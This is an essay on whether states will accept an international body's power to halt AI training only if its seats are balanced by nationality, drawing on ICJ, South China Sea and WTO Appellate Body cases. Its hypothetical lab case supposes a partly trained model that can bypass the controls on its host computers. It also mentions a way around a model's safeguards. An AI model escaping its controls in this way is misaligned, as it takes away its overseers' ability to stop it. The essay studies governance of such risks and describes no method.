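# Whether States Need Nationality Balance to Accept an International Safety Veto

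## What a safety veto is, and the two views of who should hold it

A safety veto is the power to stop an activity, or to refuse to let it start, on safety grounds. Aviation and nuclear regulators hold this power within individual countries. It is harder to set up between countries because a state can ignore an international body or leave it. States that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a joint project, or agree by treaty to limit it, may want one body to have the power to order a halt, and whoever drafts the agreement must decide who sits on that body. One view is that states will accept such orders only if the body includes members of their own nationality or a nationality they trust. The opposing view is that allocating seats by nationality leads to bargaining within the body and brings in members who vote as their governments wish.

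In a hypothetical case, five states fund a joint AI laboratory, and one of them hosts it. A nine-member safety body oversees the work. Three weeks into a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), the laboratory's testers report that the partly trained model can bypass the controls on the computers it runs on. The safety body votes five to four to stop the run. This decision is a halt order, a single use of a safety veto against a particular activity. The host government objects because it thinks the testers misread their results and fears that a competitor outside the project will overtake the laboratory. The order works only if the host complies, since the host's police guard the building and its grid supplies the electricity.

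Governments have already stopped AI systems, though not through a body like this one. The legal scholar Perez describes one case in *The Law of Stop* (2026). On June 12, 2026, the United States government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore worldwide access until July 1. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding stopping requirements, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

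### What counts as acceptance

Acceptance covers joining the body, obeying a particular order, and staying a member after losing, and a state can do one without the others. *Agents or Trustees?* (Alter 2008) describes how governments behave when an international court displeases them. Some attack the ruling's legal basis, and if that fails they ignore the ruling or try to place themselves outside the court's authority. More often they bypass the court by settling matters elsewhere or giving new tasks to other bodies. The laboratory's host could likewise remain a member and obey every halt order while quietly moving its most sensitive training to a national facility outside the safety body's authority.

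The claim that nationality balance is *needed* (states will not accept a safety veto without it) is also different from the claim that it is *enough* (states will accept a veto if there is balance). Either claim could be true of joining but false of obeying or staying, so there are six claims in all, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. According to the legal philosopher Torbisco-Casals (2021), in *The legitimacy of international courts*, many African representatives had come to see it as biased against their continent. Fatou Bensouda of The Gambia became its chief prosecutor in 2012, and her appointment was a core part of the court's attempt to regain trust in Africa. In 2016 Burundi, South Africa and The Gambia gave notice that they would withdraw, though South Africa and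 The Gambia later revoked their notices. Having a national in a very senior post did not stop The Gambia from giving notice. The example is limited, because it involves a single appointment rather than overall balance, and a prosecutor rather than a judge.

All three kinds of acceptance depend on legitimacy, here meaning the belief of governments or the public that a body has the right to decide, whether or not the body deserves it. Dothan (2013), in *How International Courts Enhance Their Legitimacy*, distinguishes "specific support", approval of one judgment's content, from "diffuse support", a general readiness to accept a court's judgments, including the ones people disagree with. A safety body will need diffuse support, since a state that already agrees with a halt would probably have stopped anyway.

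### The argument for balance

Nationality balance is a rule or custom that distributes seats on a body by nationality so that rival states or groups all have members, often in equal numbers. The argument for it starts with the losing state's limited knowledge. That state, the host, did not run the tests, some of the evidence may be secret or too technical for its ministers to judge, and it may have only days to respond.

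The safety body can assure the host that the danger is real, but a body that wanted to stop the run for a bad reason, such as slowing the host down, would say the same. Game theorists call statements that are as easy to make falsely as truthfully "cheap talk". *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) uses a formal model of cheap talk to examine when a go-between is believable. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the ruler did not believe it. Haig, by his own account, sympathised with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic, while Russian sources were describing a NATO ground attack as a serious prospect. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Russia was believable because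 it was known to favour Serbia and so had no reason to exaggerate the threat.

Surprisingly, the model implies that neither side should believe a neutral mediator who says the other will fight. Because she cares only about avoiding war, she has a reason to say this whether or not it is true. A mediator who shares a party's preferences would advise that party to stand firm if standing firm were safe, so when she counsels restraint, the party has reason to believe the other side will fight.

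The same reasoning seems to carry over to a safety body. An official who cares only about preventing accidents has some reason to overstate a hazard. A member who wanted the host's training run to succeed but voted to stop it after seeing the test results provides much better evidence that the hazard is real. This is only an analogy, because Kydd's mediators pass on information about an opponent's willingness to fight and do not decide anything. Kydd also cites a counterargument to his 1999 case, that Russia's preferences had already diverged from Milosevic's and the threat of invasion mattered little.

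A trusted member can also report on the process. Alter draws on the judicial scholar Martin Shapiro, who argues that courts depend on persuading the loser that it had a fair chance of winning. The host's national can sit in on deliberations that its government cannot attend, and can tell the government whether the other members read the evidence and heard the objections. Rosenberg (2015) discusses commercial and investment arbitration, where each side commonly names one member of the panel, and lists the parties' right to choose arbitrators and an arbitrator's ability to dissent as two elements of perceived legitimacy. If the member a state chose could have dissented but did not, that member has in effect endorsed the result, and on this argument the state then tolerates its loss.

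A trusted member can also make acceptance less likely. If that member dissents, the host has an insider's account of what the majority got wrong, and obeying becomes harder to defend at home. Having a trusted member therefore doesn't guarantee acceptance, because acceptance then depends on what that member concludes.

### A seat, equal seats and a national veto

The argument so far supports having a witness on the body, but it does not by itself support equal numbers. The witness need not be a national of the host if the host trusts somebody else. People use "representation" for arrangements that affect a halt order in very different ways.

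A state with a seat has one national among the members. That member can see the evidence, argue and dissent, but the others can outvote them. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has one judge from each member state. Under equal seats, rival states have the same number of members. There may also be neutral members, who are nationals of neither state in the dispute. A national veto lets a single state, or its member, block a decision of the body. The table assumes that a halt needs five votes and that every member from the host votes against it.

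| Arrangement | Members | What a halt order needs |
|---|---|---|
| A seat | One from the host, eight others | Five of the other eight |
| Equal seats with neutral members | Three from the host, three from its rival, three neutral | Five of the other six |
| Equal seats without neutral members | Four from the host, four from its rival | Cannot pass; the most it can get is a four–four tie |
| National veto for the host | Any of the above | Cannot pass |

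The effect of a tie or a veto depends on what happens by default when the body cannot agree. In the table, a run continues unless the body stops it. If every large run instead needed the body's permission, a four–four tie would stop the host's project, and a rival with a national veto could shut it down. A government that wants a veto for itself under the first rule could have good reason to fear other governments' vetoes under the second.

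### The argument against balance

When seats are allocated by nationality, governments can bargain over them. Torbisco-Casals, drawing on the international lawyer Nienke Grossman, observes that states often use nominations to international courts to reward political loyalty or advance political agendas. Members who owe their seats to such bargains may then vote as those governments want.

Arbitration lawyers have argued for years over whether arbitrators favor the party that appointed them. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, defends a 2009 study of investment arbitration, in which panels hear foreign investors' claims against states. The study reported that every separate opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator came from the losing side's appointee. But the winner's appointee has little to dissent from, so even honest arbitrators' dissents would tend to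 follow the same pattern. A more useful measure would be how often appointees vote against the side that chose them, which a count of dissents leaves out. Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, reject the presumption that party-appointed arbitrators are untrustworthy, and *Reconceptualizing the party-appointed arbitrator and the meaning of impartiality* (2023) finds most of the empirical claims of bias deeply flawed in substance and method.

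Better evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights. Dothan cites a 2008 study by the political scientist Erik Voeten, who found that judges there favour their home states but rarely cast the deciding vote, so their bias saved states from an adverse judgment in very few cases. This is reassuring about giving a state one seat among many, but much less so about equal seats. In the table's nine-member body, if the three members from the host are loyal to it, a halt needs five of the remaining six votes.

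Deadlock is then most likely when the evidence is ambiguous and the stakes are high, which is when the body matters most. In those cases, loyal members divide along national lines, and the default outcome applies. If a model is plainly dangerous, members from both sides can vote to stop it, and the host might have stopped it on its own.

Nationality balance gives each state a member to trust, but it also gives each state a rival's member to suspect. The arbitrator Jan Paulsson argued in a 2010 lecture, summarized by the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, that nobody can expect a party to accept the legitimacy of an award by its opponent's arbitrator. According to his account in Wolters Kluwer's *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?*, arbitrators whom the parties choose jointly or a neutral institution appoints all enjoy equal confidence, while one-sided appointments make the deliberations more adversarial.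 Only evidence can settle whether a state's trust in its own member outweighs its suspicion of the rival's.

### Delegates and trustees

Both arguments depend on how members behave once seated. A delegate votes as the appointing government wishes, while a trustee decides on his or her own judgement under the body's rules. The distinction follows Alter, who calls delegates "agents" and treats the two types as ends of a continuum. Governments choose delegates for their faithfulness, to save themselves work. They choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation, and authorize them to use their best judgement on behalf of a beneficiary other than the governments themselves. Governments appoint trustees to gain credibility, because a member who follows instructions cannot convince anyone else that the decision was sound.

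The legal scholar Paul Stephan, whom Alter quotes, doubts that the difference holds in practice, because members who know that states can replace them have a reason not to upset the states that nominate them. Alter replies that such threats work poorly on trustees, who may accept a political sanction to protect their reputation, and that no single state controls who gets onto an international court. Her second point is weaker for a balanced safety body if each state fills its own seats, because a state could then decline to renew a member who voted for a halt. Non-renewable terms can remove some of this pressure. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights now serve a single nine-year term, so governments can no longer reward them with re-election.

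The argument for balance depends on having a member whose sympathies the state recognizes. But a pure delegate would not serve this purpose, because a government learns nothing from a vote it dictated. The most useful member would share the state's outlook but not take its orders. In a hybrid design meant to produce such members, states balance the nominations, but the members decide under rules that limit government influence. The legal scholars Eric Posner and John Yoo, however, argue that tribunals work better when their members depend on the states that appoint them.

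### The moral case for a diverse bench

So far the case for balance has been practical, since balance might get states to comply. Torbisco-Casals makes a moral case for more diverse international courts. She separates sociological legitimacy, which is what people believe about a court's authority, from normative legitimacy, which is whether that authority is rightful, and focuses mainly on the second. She argues that international courts now make law as well as settle disputes, so the consent of states is not a sufficient basis for their power. She gives three reasons for more diverse benches. Democracy requires that the groups a court binds have some voice in it. Groups that expect unfair treatment trust a court more when people like them sit on it. Judges from different backgrounds also notice things that a uniform bench misses. She illustrates this last reason with the Turkish headscarf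 case of 2005, in which Judge Tulkens, dissenting alone at the European Court of Human Rights, pointed out that the court's debate lacked the opinion of women, both those who wear the headscarf and those who do not.

This only partly supports the first view. Torbisco-Casals wants diversity that goes "beyond mere nationality representation" to include gender, race, culture and marginalized groups. A safety body with three senior officials from each of two great powers could be perfectly balanced by nationality and still fail her standard. She also concedes that diversity may not increase acceptance everywhere, since populist governments might see a more diverse court as a greater threat. A body can therefore deserve acceptance without getting it, and in the laboratory example the training run stops only if the host's government complies.

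### Four questions for each case

The evidence on whether governments behave as either view predicts comes from the historical record: courts that ruled against states, inspectors whom states let in or turned away, and joint projects with the power to halt work. To make such different cases comparable, the same four questions apply to each. Who sat on the body? What did it order or decide? Did the state join, obey and stay? What besides nationality explains the result? The last question matters most, because a state may obey when the halt did it little harm or when it feared losing money, and it may defy a body on which its own nationals sat because the stakes were too high for any membership rule to matter.

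The best-known cases overrepresent defiance, because scholars and journalists write about powerful states that defy decisions, while governments that quietly comply attract little attention. These cases therefore cannot show how often states accept or reject an adverse decision. They can still test the strict claims that states obey a body only if it has nationality balance and that balance is always enough to keep a member, because a single counterexample refutes either claim.

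## Two great powers that rejected rulings: the United States in 1986 and China in 2016

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels against Nicaragua's government and mining its harbours. One of the judges was American. In July 2016 five arbitrators, none of them Chinese, ruled against China over the South China Sea. Both governments rejected the rulings and complained about who had made them. Such a complaint can explain a refusal only if the government already knew who the judges or arbitrators were when it refused, so the timing of each refusal matters as much as the complaint.

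### The judge named for a case

The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the ICJ's fifteen judges, no two of whom may come from the same state. Judges may hear cases involving their own countries. If only one side has a national on the bench, the other may name an extra judge for that case (a judge ad hoc). If neither side does, each may name one. Both sides can therefore have equal seats, while a large majority of the judges are neutral.

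Ten jurists drafted this rule in The Hague in the summer of 1920, for the court that preceded the ICJ. *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism to Serving the Community* (Kirchmair, 2022) recounts their debate. Lord Phillimore wanted each party to have a national on the bench to protect its interests and help the other judges understand its legal system. Mineichirō Adachi thought such a judge could help word the judgment for powerful states and for the peoples of the Far East, who would need it explained in terms of their own traditions. This is an early version of the argument that a trusted member helps the loser accept a decision.

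Albert de Lapradelle asked whether a judge ad hoc could publish a dissent. Phillimore said yes, and de Lapradelle predicted that such a judge would always dissent from a ruling against his own country. Bernard Loder, who became the first president of that earlier court, objected that parties with representatives on the bench would be practising arbitration instead of justice. He would accept assessors, who would advise without voting. Elihu Root replied that assessors would satisfy neither great powers nor small ones. The committee settled the question at a closed meeting, and no record of it exists.

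De Lapradelle exaggerated only slightly. Kirchmair relies on a 2005 study of 76 ICJ cases by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo. Elected judges sided with their home state in 49 of 56 votes, and judges ad hoc sided with the state that had named them in 94 of 104. Judges with no tie to a party voted for it about half the time. Adam Smith, another legal scholar, found a lower rate for elected judges, 70 per cent, and warned that a judge might side with the home state simply because it had the better legal case. Kirchmair answers that a better case should have won over the judges with no tie too. The figures do not establish motive, and Posner and de Figueiredo allow that the cause may be psychological or cultural, so a judge who votes for the home state is not necessarily following its instructions.

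Tom Dannenbaum argued in *Nationality and the International Judge* (2012) that international courts should reverse their "nationalist presumption" that a judge may sit in a case involving his or her own country, and presume instead that the judge should step aside. Dannenbaum's standard, as Kirchmair reports it, is that known facts about a judge's interests and allegiances must not give anyone reasonable cause to suspect bias. He also calls Phillimore's point about legal systems a "fig leaf", because the parties can give the court that information during the proceedings. Kirchmair proposes that ICJ judges withdraw voluntarily, which would also remove the other side's reason for naming a judge. Markovic (2014), in *International Criminal Trials and the Disqualification of Judges*, wants automatic disqualification when a trial concerns crimes by or against a judge's fellow nationals, partly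 because the parties to a conflict will treat nationality as a sign of bias however the judge behaves. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, lets no party challenge the bench over nationality.

Dannenbaum's reform would remove the member who, according to the argument for balance, reassures the losing state. The Nicaragua case gives some idea of how much that member reassures a losing state.

### The United States and Nicaragua

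In 1946 the United States accepted the "compulsory jurisdiction" of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), with reservations. Any state that had made the same commitment could then sue it without its further consent. On 6 April 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the UN Secretary-General to exclude disputes with Central American states for two years. Nicaragua filed its case three days later (ICJ, 1984). It argued in its written pleading that the letter had no legal effect. According to a press report from that month in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, State Department officials acknowledged that the United States had never before acted to block a specific dispute.

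Shultz gave the regional peace talks as his reason and did not mention the judges, although the elected judges were already in office. The only judge not yet known was Nicaragua's judge ad hoc, and Nicaragua chose a Frenchman, Claude-Albert Colliard. Given this timing, Washington's view of the bench could have affected its decision.

The American judge was Stephen Schwebel. He voted against his government more than once.

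| Date | Decision | Vote | Schwebel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1984 | The United States should stop mining or blocking Nicaragua's ports | Unanimous | For |
| 10 May 1984 | Military activities should not jeopardize Nicaragua's sovereignty | 14–1 | Against |
| 26 November 1984 | The court has jurisdiction under the two states' general declarations | 11–5 | Against |
| 26 November 1984 | The court has jurisdiction on at least one ground | 15–1 | Against |
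| 27 June 1986 | The United States must cease its unlawful acts | 12–3 | Against |
| 27 June 1986 | The United States broke the law by not warning shipping of the mines | 14–1 | For |

The first of these decisions comes closest to a halt order. It cost the United States little, because the mining had already ended.

The five dissenters of November 1984 had a serious legal point. Nicaragua had declared in 1929 that it accepted the earlier court's jurisdiction, but it never finished ratifying that court's founding document. Schwebel concluded in his dissent that Nicaragua therefore had no right to rely on the declaration (International Court of Justice, 1984). But fourteen judges also found jurisdiction under a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries, and only Schwebel thought the court had no jurisdiction at all.

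The United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case at the International Court of Justice. *Correspondence* (1985), a published letter defending the decision, confirms the date. The Reagan Library holds a December 1984 draft of the announcement in a folder titled *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*. Most of the draft concerns jurisdiction and the claim that an armed conflict was a political matter unsuited to any court. The drafters mentioned the 11–5 vote but left out the 15–1 vote. They also used the dissents to support rejecting the ruling, quoting judges who had called the judgment "untenable" and "astonishing" and adding that the government agreed.

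The draft makes two objections to the judges. One is that 11 of the 16 came from countries that did not accept compulsory jurisdiction. This objection was about reciprocity, because judges whose own governments could not be sued in this way were deciding whether the United States could be. Adding American judges would not have answered it, but reserving seats for judges from states that accept the same obligations might have.

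The second objection concerned secrecy. The government claimed that the evidence of Nicaragua's aggression came largely from sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or before a court that included "two judges from Warsaw Pact nations". These were Platon Morozov of the Soviet Union and Manfred Lachs of Poland, both from countries in the Soviet-led military alliance. The stated fear was that secrets would reach Moscow, however the two judges voted. Their votes did not decide jurisdiction either, since Nicaragua would still have won the closest jurisdictional question by nine votes to seven if both had switched sides. A body that ordered halts to AI training would have the same problem with secrecy, because its members would need to see details of systems that governments hide from their rivals. Governments may therefore find a seat for a rival's national unacceptable even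 if they expect that member to vote honestly.

Lachs replied in *Separate opinion of Judge Lachs* (1986), noting that by then only one judge from the alliance was still involved in the case. He argued that a judge whose nationality made him unfit for this case would be unfit for every case, and that judges had to cut their ties with their governments on joining the court. As a counterexample to national voting, he cited the 1980 Tehran hostages case, which the United States had brought against Iran. Lachs had voted with the majority that Iran had violated its obligations. Morozov had voted against that finding but joined the unanimous order to release the hostages.

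The hostages case also weakens the American complaint because the United States chose to sue in a court where the same two judges sat, and raised no objection to them when it won. It could fairly reply that it had no secret evidence at stake in 1980, but an objection to showing secrets to this court does not explain why it also rejected the court's authority over the dispute. There is also no good evidence that judges vote with their country's allies. Markovic reads the research as showing bias towards the home state but no wider geopolitical bias. Posner and de Figueiredo reported that judges from democracies tend to favour democracies, but Kirchmair points out that this may be because autocracies break international law more often.

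In October 1985 President Reagan ended American acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985) reported that the United States would still go to the court when a treaty required it or when both sides agreed to bring a particular case. The United States remained a party to the court's statute, and Schwebel kept his seat. In terms of the three kinds of acceptance, the United States refused to obey and narrowed the jurisdiction it had joined, but it did not leave.

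### A smaller bench without the rival's judges

The December 1984 draft includes praise for the use of the court's special chambers. Earlier that year, a chamber of five judges had drawn the sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine. The full court appoints a chamber's members, but its president may first consult the parties about them, so governments have some means of avoiding judges they distrust. The five judges in the Gulf of Maine case came from the United States, Canada, France, Italy and West Germany, all members of NATO. The United States and Canada both accepted the boundary, though neither got everything it had claimed.

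The United States later proposed the same procedure to Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Support for World Court* reported that five judges selected by the parties would hear cases between the two powers, which would exclude judges whom either side saw as hostile. The paper's *After Rebuffing World Court, U.S. Calls on Moscow to Accept Rulings* reported that the proposal also limited the court to a list of specific disputes and that both sides would agree in advance to accept the verdict.

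The composition of the bench did matter to American officials. They already had a guaranteed American seat, but they also wanted to keep certain judges off the bench and to choose which disputes reached it. The Gulf of Maine result does not show how much each of these two conditions mattered. The dispute was also between allies, over fishing grounds and seabed, and the United States might well have accepted the same boundary from the full court.

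A case from 1989 is slightly more informative. The United States sued Italy before a chamber that included Schwebel and lost by four votes to one, with Schwebel dissenting. It accepted the loss, but the chamber had only rejected an American claim for compensation, so the United States did not have to stop doing anything.

### China and the South China Sea

Long before anyone chose an arbitrator, China had shown that it did not want outsiders to decide its dispute with the Philippines. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets one member take another to arbitration but also lets members exclude some subjects in advance. In 2006 China excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic title and military activities. The Philippines began its case on 22 January 2013 and framed it to avoid those subjects. On 19 February China returned the papers and refused to take part.

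At that point only one of the five arbitrators had been chosen. The Philippines had named Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German. Under the convention each side names one arbitrator, who may be its own national, and the two sides try to agree on the other three. If a side names nobody, or the sides cannot agree, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea fills the places, and he may not choose a national of either party. The president at the time, the Japanese former diplomat Shunji Yanai, appointed the remaining four in March and April, including Stanisław Pawlak of Poland for the place China had left empty. One of Yanai's first choices, Chris Pinto of Sri Lanka, withdrew because his wife was a Philippine national, and Thomas Mensah of Ghana replaced him as presiding arbitrator. The other two members were Jean-Pierre Cot of France and Alfred Soons of the Netherlands.

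China objected in a position paper of December 2014, arguing that the real dispute was about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover; that the two countries had agreed to negotiate; and that in any case the claims belonged to a boundary dispute China had excluded. None of these arguments concerned who the arbitrators were, although China had known all five names for more than a year.

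The tribunal's five arbitrators issued a unanimous final award on 12 July 2016. They found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which it draws around most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration, building an artificial island inside the Philippines' economic zone, and keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. Most of the award declares what the law is. It sets no timetable for withdrawal and does not order China to dismantle anything, so compliance is harder to define than it would be for an order to stop a particular activity.

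China declared the award null and void the same day. At a press conference in Beijing on 13 July, Vice Foreign Minister Liu Zhenmin attacked the tribunal's membership. He said that Yanai had appointed four of the five arbitrators, and he questioned Yanai's neutrality because of his nationality and his work for the Japanese government. Liu added that four arbitrators were Europeans and that the fifth, Mensah, had lived in Europe for a long time. He asked whether they could understand Asian culture or the history of the South China Sea, and contrasted the tribunal with the ICJ, whose statute calls for judges from the world's main civilizations and legal systems.

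Some of this criticism is reasonable. Adachi had worried about something similar in 1920, and a tribunal with no Asian member is an odd choice for a dispute between two Asian states. But the criticism came three years too late to explain China's refusal to participate, which preceded all of Yanai's appointments. By refusing, China gave up its own choice of arbitrator and its say over three others. Even if it had taken part, Yanai would still have filled any places on which the two sides disagreed. China knew in February 2013 that a Japanese official held this power, so distrust of him could have contributed to the refusal. But the 2006 exclusions predate Yanai's presidency, and China gave other reasons at the time.

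### What the two governments did later

Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to enforce the 1986 judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolution that October. Congress had just approved new military aid for the rebels, but it let that aid end in 1988, after officials had admitted secretly funding the rebels with money from arms sales to Iran. In 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the government that had brought the case, and the United States lifted its trade embargo. The new government dropped the claim for compensation the following year. By then the United States had stopped most of what the court had told it to stop, but the scandal and the election explain this much better than the judgment does.

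China's behaviour changed less. In October 2016, after the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, visited Beijing and agreed to set the award aside, Filipino fishermen could fish around Scarborough Shoal again. This matched one of the tribunal's findings, but China presented it as a product of better relations and kept its coast guard there. By 2023, when the Philippines had a different president, Chinese vessels were again obstructing Filipino boats, at one point with a floating barrier. China has never accepted the award, but it has remained a member of the convention and continued to nominate judges for the law of the sea tribunal.

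Both states had other reasons to refuse that would have applied to almost any panel of judges. The United States regarded the fighting in Central America as part of its contest with the Soviet Union, and China was defending territorial claims and military positions. Neither had much to fear from enforcement, because both could veto action in the Security Council, and the arbitrators in the South China Sea case had no means of enforcing their award.

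The American case refutes the claim that nationality balance always secures obedience. The United States and Nicaragua each had one judge on the bench, and the American judge even agreed with some of the findings against the United States. The most telling of those votes was on the failure to warn shipping, but the United States had already left the proceedings by then and ignored it.

The Chinese case is much weaker evidence on whether a state needs a national on the bench. China rejected a tribunal without one, as the argument for balance predicts, but it would have rejected the proceedings anyway on the grounds it gave in 2013. If China had named a Chinese arbitrator, he or she would probably have dissented, judging by the ICJ's voting record, and Beijing would have had a 4–1 award to attack instead of a unanimous one. A Chinese arbitrator's vote against China would have been a more serious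 test. That has not happened in this dispute, though researchers have used a survey experiment to study how a Chinese judge's deciding vote affects public opinion.

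## The WTO Appellate Body: a customary American seat that did not keep American support

From 1995 to December 2019, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) always had an American member. The body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, and a state that lost had to change the tariff, subsidy or regulation at issue. The United States stayed in the WTO but eventually stopped the Appellate Body from working by refusing to agree to new members.

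### Seven seats and two opposite voting rules

A trade dispute goes first to a panel, usually of three people appointed for that case only. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms, renewable once. Three of the seven heard each appeal. The WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, could reject a ruling only by a consensus that included the winner, so rulings took effect almost automatically. If the loser did not comply, the winner could seek permission to raise tariffs against it.

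The same Dispute Settlement Body chose the Appellate Body's members, and according to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development organization, it did so by consensus among all WTO members. A single government could therefore block a candidate, although it could not block a ruling.

The treaty reserved no seat for any country and required only that the membership be "broadly representative of membership in the WTO". The journalist Chakravarthi Raghavan (1995), in *WTO Establishes Appellate Body*, reported that the United States and the European Union (EU) each first claimed two of the seven seats, backed down when others objected, and got one. Diplomats also told him of rumours that Washington had objected to an Indian and a Swiss candidate whom it thought too independent, and that the EU had blocked an Australian. India publicly complained that the selectors had let a few delegations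 name candidates they opposed without giving reasons.

By custom, some seats then stayed with the same countries. Bacchus (2002), the first American member, listed his early and later colleagues, and new Egyptian and Japanese members had replaced their compatriots. Four Americans held the American seat in turn. The seat was a weaker position than a judgeship at the International Court of Justice, because three members heard each appeal by rotation, regardless of nationality. Many American cases therefore had no American on the bench, although all seven members exchanged views before each ruling.

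### From second terms to no appointments at all

For years the WTO reappointed every member who wanted a second term. The first doubts arose in 2007, when the American member Merit Janow left after one term and observers speculated that Washington had linked her reappointment to particular rulings. Her successor, Jennifer Hillman, writes in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* that her own case went beyond speculation. In 2011 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which handles American trade negotiations and disputes, did not support her for a second term. The trade press reported that USTR hoped for a successor more willing to "boldly defend U.S. interests" and faulted her for dissenting too little in cases about trade remedies, which are extra duties and other limits that governments place on imports that harm domestic industries. Hillman answers that she heard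 only one case directly challenging an American trade remedy, and that the Appellate Body upheld the measure.

If the press reports are right, USTR wanted the American member to act almost as a US delegate. Even so, an American replaced Janow and another American, Thomas Graham, replaced Hillman, so the United States was never at risk of losing the seat.

In 2016 the United States went further and blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea. It openly cited four cases he had heard as one of three members. In one of them, between Panama and Argentina, the United States was neither complainant nor defendant. Other governments objected that a state should not punish a member for his rulings.

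Vacancies began to accumulate in 2017, when one term expired in June, another member resigned in August, and a third was due to leave in December. The United States blocked the selection of replacements until other WTO members dealt with its complaints. The terms of Graham and an Indian member, Ujal Singh Bhatia, ended on 10 December 2019. That left only Hong Zhao of China, and an appeal needed three members. Her term ended in November 2020. All seven seats have been empty since, including the customary American one, which the United States had to give up to stop the Appellate Body.

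### The American reasons and the replies

The fullest American explanation is USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Some of its complaints concern procedure: the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish appeals after their terms had ended, reviewed questions of fact when it had authority only over law, and gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide. It also expected panels to follow its earlier rulings, which in USTR's view turned a service for settling disputes into a lawmaker.

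Other complaints concern the results of rulings, such as those on "zeroing". A company dumps goods when it sells them abroad below their normal value, and the importing country may then add a duty. Suppose a company makes two equal sales, one $10 below normal value and the other $10 above. On average there is no dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the second sale as zero, finds average dumping of $5, and can charge a duty. The Appellate Body prohibited the method. USTR replied that the treaty contains no such prohibition, and that in this and other rulings the Appellate Body had created obligations the United States never agreed to.

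None of the complaints USTR listed was about the members' nationalities. USTR said the Appellate Body's errors favoured "non-market economies" such as China, but that point was about who gained from the rulings. Its most basic objection was that Americans should not have to follow a rule made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of their government or Congress. That objection would still apply if one of the three were American, and arguably if all three were.

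The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* reports that the body's defenders point to its limited resources and to vague wording in the treaties. Members had to decide each appeal even when the wording was vague, and the losing side could see either answer as a new rule. On deadlines, Hillman notes that appeals became more numerous, longer and more complex after 2012, and that empty seats made the delays worse. She accepts that some other governments shared the American concern about overlong reports and rigid use of past rulings, though they did not approve of blocking the appointment of members.

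She also suggests that governments could correct the Appellate Body by adopting their own binding interpretations of the treaties. This reply is weaker than it looks, because such an interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's members, which a government that has just lost a case will rarely get. The United States had a real grievance about the lack of any practical way to overturn a ruling, whether or not its response was justified.

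The United States had obeyed some costly rulings before this. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted his tariffs on imported steel after the Appellate Body ruled against them. The EU was about to retaliate with tariffs on American goods, which probably explains his decision better than having an American on the Appellate Body does.

### Appeals to an empty bench

A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. Since no one can now hear an appeal, a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing, and so keep its measure in place. Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* calls this appealing "into the void" and finds that it has happened to most panel reports.

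The United States used this default itself in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. At the same meeting, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal from 130 WTO members to fill the seven seats (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By 23 June, it had done so 98 times (Moroses 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*).

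American opposition has continued under presidents of both parties, so one president's dislike of international bodies does not explain it. The Obama administration blocked Chang's reappointment, the first Trump administration blocked appointments until the bench was empty, and the Biden administration kept it empty. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025), American officials stressed that their concerns had persisted across administrations, and in April 2026 they repeated that nobody had addressed them. Talks on reform have also stalled. At a meeting on 24 July 2026, the EU (2026) said that they should resume "when the conditions are ripe" and that conditions had not changed.

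Meanwhile, some WTO members use the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute. Its participants, which include the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from a standing pool. The first pool included Thomas Cottier, the Swiss candidate whom the United States had reportedly kept off the Appellate Body in 1995. At the July meeting, the EU urged more governments to join. The arrangement restores appeals for states that want them, but it cannot bind those that stay out, which are the states a safety body would most need to bind.

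### Independence, reappointment and published votes

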